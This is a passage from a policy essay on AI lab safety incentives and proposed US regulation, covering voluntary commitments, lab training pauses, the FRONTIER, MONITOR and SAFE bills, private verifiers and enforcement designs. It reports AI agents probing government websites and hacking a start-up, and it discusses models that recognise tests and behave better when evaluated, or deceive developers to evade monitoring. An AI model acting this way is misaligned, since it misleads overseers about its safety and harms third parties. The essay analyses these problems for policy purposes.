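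An honest audit would also need to have consequences for the lab. The Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to read the reports and punish the worst offenders. The companies' accord with the White House has no penalties, so a critical audit would affect a lab mainly through publicity, and only if someone published it.

### How well labs keep voluntary promises

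Labs have made many safety promises that no law enforces. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the promises they began making to the Biden administration in 2023. They broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from each company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

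The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some of those companies may have had excellent security and kept quiet about it, since describing defences in detail can help an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that for most of the commitments, companies had never promised to publish evidence. Their score therefore measures what a company has shown the public, so a lab with strong but secret security would score below one with weaker security that it had described well in public.

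In a later promise that was easier to check, 20 companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so by the following year, including all three Chinese signatories.

The published safety frameworks are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare 12 of them with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to tell later whether they broke a promise. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow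 without breaking their own.

A company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its rivals would have scored 54%, which suggests that better frameworks are feasible. But a good lawyer could probably copy most of that text in a few weeks without anyone changing a model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored only whether commitments were present, not their quality or whether companies kept them. If a government turned their criteria into a legal test, labs would quickly improve their frameworks but might not improve their behaviour.

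The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to cover companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments replaced it with anything durable.

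The experts chose their own weights, and another panel might have graded differently. The evidence that companies have retreated from their promises to pause depends less on judgment, because it appears in their own documents. A company gives up a lot by keeping such a promise, and without a law it faces little penalty for withdrawing it.

### What labs did without an order

Labs have nevertheless taken some burdensome steps that no law required. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

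OpenAI went further in August, after a security incident involving its systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that there was also early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company denied it was simply reacting to the breach.

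OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring a model adds about 20% to the computing cost of running it.

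The safeguards did not prevent another incident. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, like those aviation and nuclear companies write, an aspiration for now.

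Anthropic was slower than OpenAI to stop work. In August it said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

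These measures are good evidence that b, the private benefit of safety work, is well above zero. If a six-week delay in training also delayed the finished model by six weeks, it would cost a lab $420 million at $10 million a day. A company that cared only about the small fines in current American law would not pay that.

The source of the benefit is harder to identify. A lab whose models break into other companies' systems may lose customers, face lawsuits or drive away its own staff. It may also expect the government to step in if it does nothing, in which case the threat of regulation is part of the reason it acts. OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing incidents, when all these pressures were strongest, and Anthropic announced its delay on the day Amodei proposed new legislation. Some of the people who made these decisions presumably also thought carrying on would be dangerous.

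A pause also has some publicity value, but it is an expensive way to look careful. Outsiders can't easily check how much work stopped. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during its August measures, and a lab could announce a pause it needed anyway because its chips were late.

Voluntary restraint is least reliable when a lab is behind its competitors. A company with the best model can delay for six weeks and stay in front, while a company in third place may think the same delay would ruin it. The Future of Life Institute noted that the leading labs' support for a broader pause depended on rivals in several countries stopping too. OpenAI's pauses later that summer show that labs will sometimes stop for a couple of weeks at a time without waiting for their rivals.

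### When a model recognises a test

A lab can also buy appearance by accident, because models that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better in the test.

Suppose a model helps with 20% of criminal hacking requests in ordinary use. In a test, it recognises half of the requests as artificial and refuses all of those, so it helps with only 10%. The lab then trains it to refuse more often, using similar artificial requests. The model might learn to refuse criminals, as the lab intended, or it might only get better at spotting artificial requests. If it now recognised 90% of them, it would help with 2% of the requests in the test and still help with 20% of real ones. The lab would have spent its money in good faith, but its staff and the regulator would wrongly think the training had made the model five times safer.

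Misleading test results do the most damage under a rule that relies on a test score, because no other evidence counts. But courts and officials also rely heavily on test results when they judge a lab's care. Keeping the test questions secret makes deliberate cheating harder, but the results can still mislead if the model can tell from the style of a question that it is being tested.

Even a model that doesn't recognise when it is being tested can pass its tests and fail later. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company attributed some of the danger to the model's persistence, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted than a short test would.

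Evidence from ordinary use would help with both problems. A regulator could require a lab to compare how its model handles test requests with how it handles a random sample of real ones, with users' identities removed. A large difference would suggest that the test made the model look better than it is. Detectors that read a model's internal activity might show when it had recognised a test, but the lab would first have to show that the detectors worked. For the rarest and most dangerous requests, there may be too few real examples to compare.

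### What nobody can measure yet

Almost every quantity in the formula is uncertain for AI labs. The cost of a delay, K, is the easiest to estimate, because a lab knows roughly what its new model would earn. The cost of safety work is harder to estimate, since much of that work has more than one purpose. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two labs could count the same work very differently. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is useful, but it covers only one kind of safety work and leaves out the researchers' salaries.

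The effect of safety work on actual harm is even harder to measure. Duflo and colleagues could test the water leaving a factory, but researchers have no similar test for an AI lab. A study that found more spending on safety therefore couldn't show how much the spending had reduced the danger.

The missing number a government could most easily supply is p₀ − p₁, the effect of a lab's safety work on the regulator's own decision. Before reading a lab's safety evidence, officials could record how likely they were to approve the release, based only on what the model could do and who had made it. They could record a second estimate after reading the evidence. If the two estimates hardly ever differed, the officials would know that their decisions gave labs very little reason to do safety work.

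## Proposals that combine rules, standards and discretion

In late 2026, members of Congress proposed bills that combine rules, standards and discretion. The bills differ mainly in which decisions they fix in advance. A bill can define exactly which labs it covers, for example, and still let the Commerce Secretary block a model for almost any reason. Under these bills or any other law, a record of how often safety evidence changes officials' decisions would be useful.

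### Three bills in Congress

The oldest of the three bills began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft published in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override made it harmful on balance.

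On 23 July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the act as a risk-based national framework. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan revised it again in November. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the new version sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successor without human help. Obernolte has not formally joined this version.

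Two more bills followed within weeks. Senator Adam Schiff proposed the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican among them, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a draft text on 2 December. The table relies mostly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares all three bills.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
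|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | Developing or deploying a frontier model | Releasing an advanced model | Using a frontier model internally or releasing it |
| Main duty | Audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, with no binding federal safety standards | Obtain approval before release | Meet safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the lab |
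| Who can block a model | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary |
| Where officials have most discretion | Deciding to block | Every approval | Setting the standards, and emergency orders |

FRONTIER gives officials a strong power to block models but gives labs little guidance about when they might use it. A lab could pass its audit, report every incident on time and still have its model blocked, because no federal standard defines how safe a model must be. The verifiers may have slightly more guidance. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms that the June draft defined.

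MONITOR is a licensing law, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A public statute would still be better than an unpublished framework, but Diver's warning about vague licensing criteria applies to MONITOR.

SAFE would have officials turn a broad aim into binding requirements, much as Schuett and colleagues advised regulators to do once they knew enough. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a lab's models gain abilities, or how much the lab puts into developing them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that the centre could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The bill comes closest to what the coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation requested in September. Those requests included examining models before internal as well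 as external use and letting states go further than Congress.

All three bills put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the export-control letter in June. A political appointee would therefore still have the power to stop a model, though each bill would define that power in a statute written for the purpose.

Hashim and colleagues do not compare how long a block could last or how a lab could appeal. Both could matter more to a lab than who tests its model. A lab has to persuade officials to lift a block that has no end date, but officials have to make the case for continuing a block if it expires after two weeks unless they give written reasons for renewing it. The SAFE sponsors promise "due process" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), along with civil penalties and an emergency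 power for "serious and immediate" danger.

Unless a statute provides otherwise, a company can ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision as arbitrary or unlawful. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from that review, so a lab that received a similar order under one of these bills would probably have a better case than Anthropic had in June. Even so, the block may end before the court rules.

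None of the bills is close to becoming law. The present Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won both houses in November, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is four short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill, and far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

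Hashim and colleagues think time is also the main weakness of SAFE. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the rate of the earlier example, five labs would release about 15 models in that time.

### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes an outline rather than a bill. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

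The waiting period is the most rule-like part of the plan, because an inspector can count days and a lab can plan around them. But someone must first decide whether a model is "much stronger" than the last, and Anthropic's chief science officer has explained how easily labs could manipulate one obvious measure. If the law used a single score, a lab might split one large improvement into three smaller ones, none of which triggered a wait. Labs would argue over every case if an official decided instead.

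A delay before internal use also gives a lab a reason to do safety work, which the other proposals mostly do not. Suppose, as an illustration that is not part of the plan, that the law set a wait of 90 days and shortened it to 60 for a lab whose evaluators confirmed that it could monitor the new model reliably. A lab that valued each day at $10 million would gain $300 million by satisfying the evaluators. It would then have almost as strong a reason to hide bad results from them as to do the safety work, so the evaluators would need to run their own tests.

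Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was received coldly outside Anthropic. Some of the distrust predates the plan. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October was much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The November plan is considerably stricter, at least on that point. Anthropic has also begun to try a short version of the wait, holding off for 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

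### Licensed verifiers and legal protection

FRONTIER and MONITOR would both use private verifiers. Some supporters of private verification would go further and give a lab legal protection if a licensed verifier approves its model. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market of licensed private regulators in 2019. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license the regulators. Each AI company would choose a regulator and follow its requirements, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that did a bad job. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, added legal protection by giving developers certified by such a regulator a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

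The idea is attractive because verifiers could update their requirements much faster than a legislature could. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, as wanting "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Start-ups with no access to the Commerce Secretary could also hire a verifier.

Competition might also make verifiers lenient. If there were five labs of equal size, a verifier that lost one would lose a fifth of the possible business. The auditors in Gujarat, whom the plants chose and paid, skewed their readings in the plants' favor for much smaller sums. It would also be difficult to hold verifiers accountable for outcomes, because if catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier would probably have a clean record for years. Assigning verifiers at random would remove most of the temptation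 to be lenient, but it would also end the market in which verifiers compete for labs' business.

Legal protection creates a separate problem for safety work beyond what the certificate requires. Suppose a certified lab still faces a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 billion, and could cut that chance to 3% by spending $30 million on better safeguards.

| Legal effect of the certificate | What the lab gains from the extra work | Does the work pay? |
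|---|---|---|
| None | $40m | Yes |
| Defeats four lawsuits in five | $8m | No |
| Defeats every lawsuit | Nothing | No |

In this example, a lab given any serious protection does only what the verifier asks. That is acceptable if the verifier asks for the right things, but much less acceptable if it mostly checks documents. A legislature could limit the damage by withdrawing the protection whenever a lab knew of a danger and concealed it from its verifier.

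A better justification for the protection is that, as Schwarcz described, a company afraid of unpredictable liability copies its competitors instead of trying something better. A verifier could spare a lab that risk by approving a promising new safeguard in advance. This would work best if the protection covered the experiment and not everything the model did.

### The reviewer's capacity

A law can require a review that no one is able to carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a required review at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

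Suppose a proper review takes ten testers three months, so ten testers can review four models a year. Reviewing ten releases a year would then require 25 testers. If the centre had only ten, six models a year would not be reviewed by the deadline. If the law approved them by default, they would be released untested, making the review meaningless for most models. If it blocked them instead, they would join a queue. The staff shortage would then amount to a ban, and whoever set the order of the queue would have a good deal of discretion not mentioned in the law.

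A law that covers internal use could require many more testers. If labs used four other models internally for every one they released, the centre would need 125 testers to review them all. Evaluators who already worked inside a lab could probably review models faster because they would know its systems.

Private verifiers could add capacity, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that this industry would have to start from scratch, and that with roughly five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent. Private firms would also recruit from the same small pool of experts as the government and the labs. Paying verifiers from a fee on labs would solve the budget problem, but the government could use the same fee to pay its own testers.

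The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm is what would give a lab's other obligations consequences, although the proposal it examines states this as a single principle without explaining how it would work. Liability has the advantage of applying even when nobody has finished a review. It could not give those obligations consequences if a verifier's certificate fully protected the lab from liability.

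### Starting with persuasion

*Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposed an influential way to combine persuasion with punishment. It was written by Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, whose work on nursing homes favoured broad standards. They drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials explain a problem and ask the company to fix it. If that fails, they send a formal warning, then seek a fine, then a criminal penalty. After that they can suspend the company's licence and, at the peak, revoke it.

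An official who follows the pyramid starts by cooperating, gets tougher if the company does not respond, and returns to cooperation once it does. Ayres and Braithwaite took this approach from tit for tat, a game-theory strategy that often does well when the same two players meet repeatedly. Frontier labs and their regulator would meet several times a year. Suppose a lab can save $20 million by skipping a safety measure, but has a 50% chance of being caught, after which officials spend an extra ten days reviewing each of its next two releases. If each day of delay costs the lab $10 million, its expected loss is $100 million. The lab therefore does better to cooperate, and the regulator rarely has to carry out the threat.

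The severe penalties at the top matter even if officials almost never use them, because they give companies a reason to settle at the bottom. The steps in between matter too. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that if an agency has only one drastic sanction, using it will be politically impossible except in extraordinary cases, so companies can ignore it the rest of the time.

In June the Commerce Department had almost no options between making a request and imposing a worldwide ban on foreign users. A fine, an order to block certain requests, or a limit on new customers would each have given it an intermediate option.

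Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed guarding against regulatory capture by giving a public interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in negotiations and the right to take the company to court. A few of the organisations that wrote to the Senate in September could perform this role if legislators found a way to protect the labs' secrets and the national-security material in reviews.

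The enforcement pyramid suits AI badly where a lab's first violation could be catastrophic, such as disabling a power grid, because escalating after a second offence would be too late. Ayres and Braithwaite did not insist on starting at the base in every case, and an AI regulator would need to start much higher when the possible harm was very large. However, officials who can choose where to start can also start higher with a lab they dislike.

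### Compulsory action at set levels

American banking law addresses the opposite problem, officials who wait too long, as they did with the thrifts in the Dallas district. In 1991 Congress responded with "prompt corrective action", under which a bank's capital ratios determine the minimum action its regulator must take. The table shows one of the ratios regulators originally used, total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets.

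| Category | Original threshold | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | Little |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank writes a plan to restore its capital and limits its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | The regulator also takes stronger steps, such as making the bank raise money or replace managers |
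| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The regulator closes or takes over the bank within 90 days, unless it documents a better option |

Regulators can still act earlier, and they can choose among several measures at each level. The law mainly stops them from doing nothing. A bank also knows in advance what will happen at each level and that it can escape the restrictions by restoring its capital.

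Congress hoped that closing weak banks sooner would save money for the deposit insurance fund. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the financial crisis and found that the procedure had not prevented widespread losses. Every bank that went through it because of falling capital and then failed after 2007 cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the procedure.

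This comparison is weaker evidence against the procedure than it seems, because it includes only banks that failed. It would miss any banks that raised capital in time because of the threat of intervention. Regulators told the GAO that the procedure did encourage banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. Still, the law was supposed to keep losses small when banks failed, and it did not.

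The GAO blamed the use of capital ratios as the trigger. Capital tends to fall only after loans have gone bad and the bank has recognized the losses, so much of the money may be gone by the time a ratio falls below a threshold. Regulators had often noticed trouble well before then but had not acted consistently. The GAO recommended that they consider adding triggers based on earlier signs, such as unsafe banking practices. Silicon Valley Bank later showed the same weakness, as its official capital ratios stayed comfortably above the thresholds until it collapsed.

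An AI law could copy this structure but use as its trigger the scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon and others, which rates the severity of safeguard bypasses. A minor bypass might give the lab 30 days to fix it, a serious one might require the lab to start sending risky requests to a weaker model within a day, and the worst might require suspension until independent testers had checked a repair. Congress worried in 1991 that officials were too lenient with banks, but a lab in Anthropic's position has more reason to worry that they will be too harsh. The AI law could therefore also forbid officials to go beyond the listed response without new evidence, which the banking law doesn't do.

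### A weakness found after release

The table tests each design against the Fable case. Three days after a model goes on sale, outside researchers report a way around its hacking safeguards, and the lab and the government disagree about how dangerous it is. The answers are inferences from what each design's supporters have published, and the speeds are rough guesses.

| Design | Likely response | Speed | Would earlier safety work have helped the lab? |
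|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | The Commerce Department decides whether to suspend | Hours to days | Only if it impressed officials |
| MONITOR | The regulator reconsiders a model it has approved | Days | Yes before launch, less clearly afterwards |
| SAFE, first 18 months | The Secretary decides whether the danger is serious and immediate | Hours | Somewhat, as evidence against an order |
| SAFE, later | Government evaluators inside the lab test the report | A day or two | Yes, if the standards reward it |
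| Amodei's plan | Embedded evaluators test the report and the government decides | A day or two | Yes, if officials listen to the evaluators |
| Licensed verifier | The verifier reconsiders its certificate | Days to weeks | In lawsuits, but not against a suspension |
| Responsive regulation | A request with a deadline, then narrow restrictions | Days | Yes, a good record earns a gentler start |
| Automatic triggers | The measured severity determines the response | As long as the test takes | Yes, if it made the bypass less serious |

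Approval before release would have done little to prevent the episode, because officials had reportedly agreed to Fable's launch. Under MONITOR, Anthropic would have held a formal approval, which might have made officials slower to blame the lab, but also slower to admit a mistake if the danger was real.

Evaluators inside the lab would have made a bigger difference. A government team with access to Fable could probably have checked within a day whether weaker public models produced the same results, as Anthropic claimed. During SAFE's first 18 months, however, the Secretary could halt a model before most of the bill's other measures took effect, presumably including the embedded evaluators. If a case like June's arose in that period, the government could have no more information than it did then, despite the better statute.

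SAFE's liability rule would probably not have covered this weakness either. It makes developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against other people, such as when an OpenAI agent hacked a start-up during testing. But if a criminal tricks a model into helping with a break-in, a court might decide that the harmful action was the criminal's.

The researchers' finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, and reporting rules could have provided a more orderly route. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft behind FRONTIER did not require actual harm for a "critical safety incident", so a serious bypass might have counted before anyone exploited it. The definition left out cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, which state laws include. A law with this wording could require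 a developer to promptly report Fable's weakness without requiring any report when a model hid what it was doing.

Whether a lab saves money by preparing depends heavily on whether officials can choose a narrow response. Suppose a lab spends $15 million on a system that can send suspicious requests to a weaker model at short notice, and has a 30% chance each year of facing a report like this. If officials always suspend the model for 18 days, the system saves the lab nothing. If they instead suspend it for one day when the lab has such a system and ten days when it doesn't, the system saves the lab $90 million each time, or an average of $27 million a year. Responsive regulation and automatic triggers both reward this kind of preparation, and FRONTIER and SAFE could too if officials used their powers narrowly.

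Automatic triggers would have focused the June dispute on measuring how much the bypass added to what attackers could already do. The score would still have depended on who ran the test. It would also have lagged behind the actual risk, the same weakness the GAO found in bank capital, because a bypass affects the score only after someone has discovered and reported it. A model could therefore have a perfect record the day before a serious attack.
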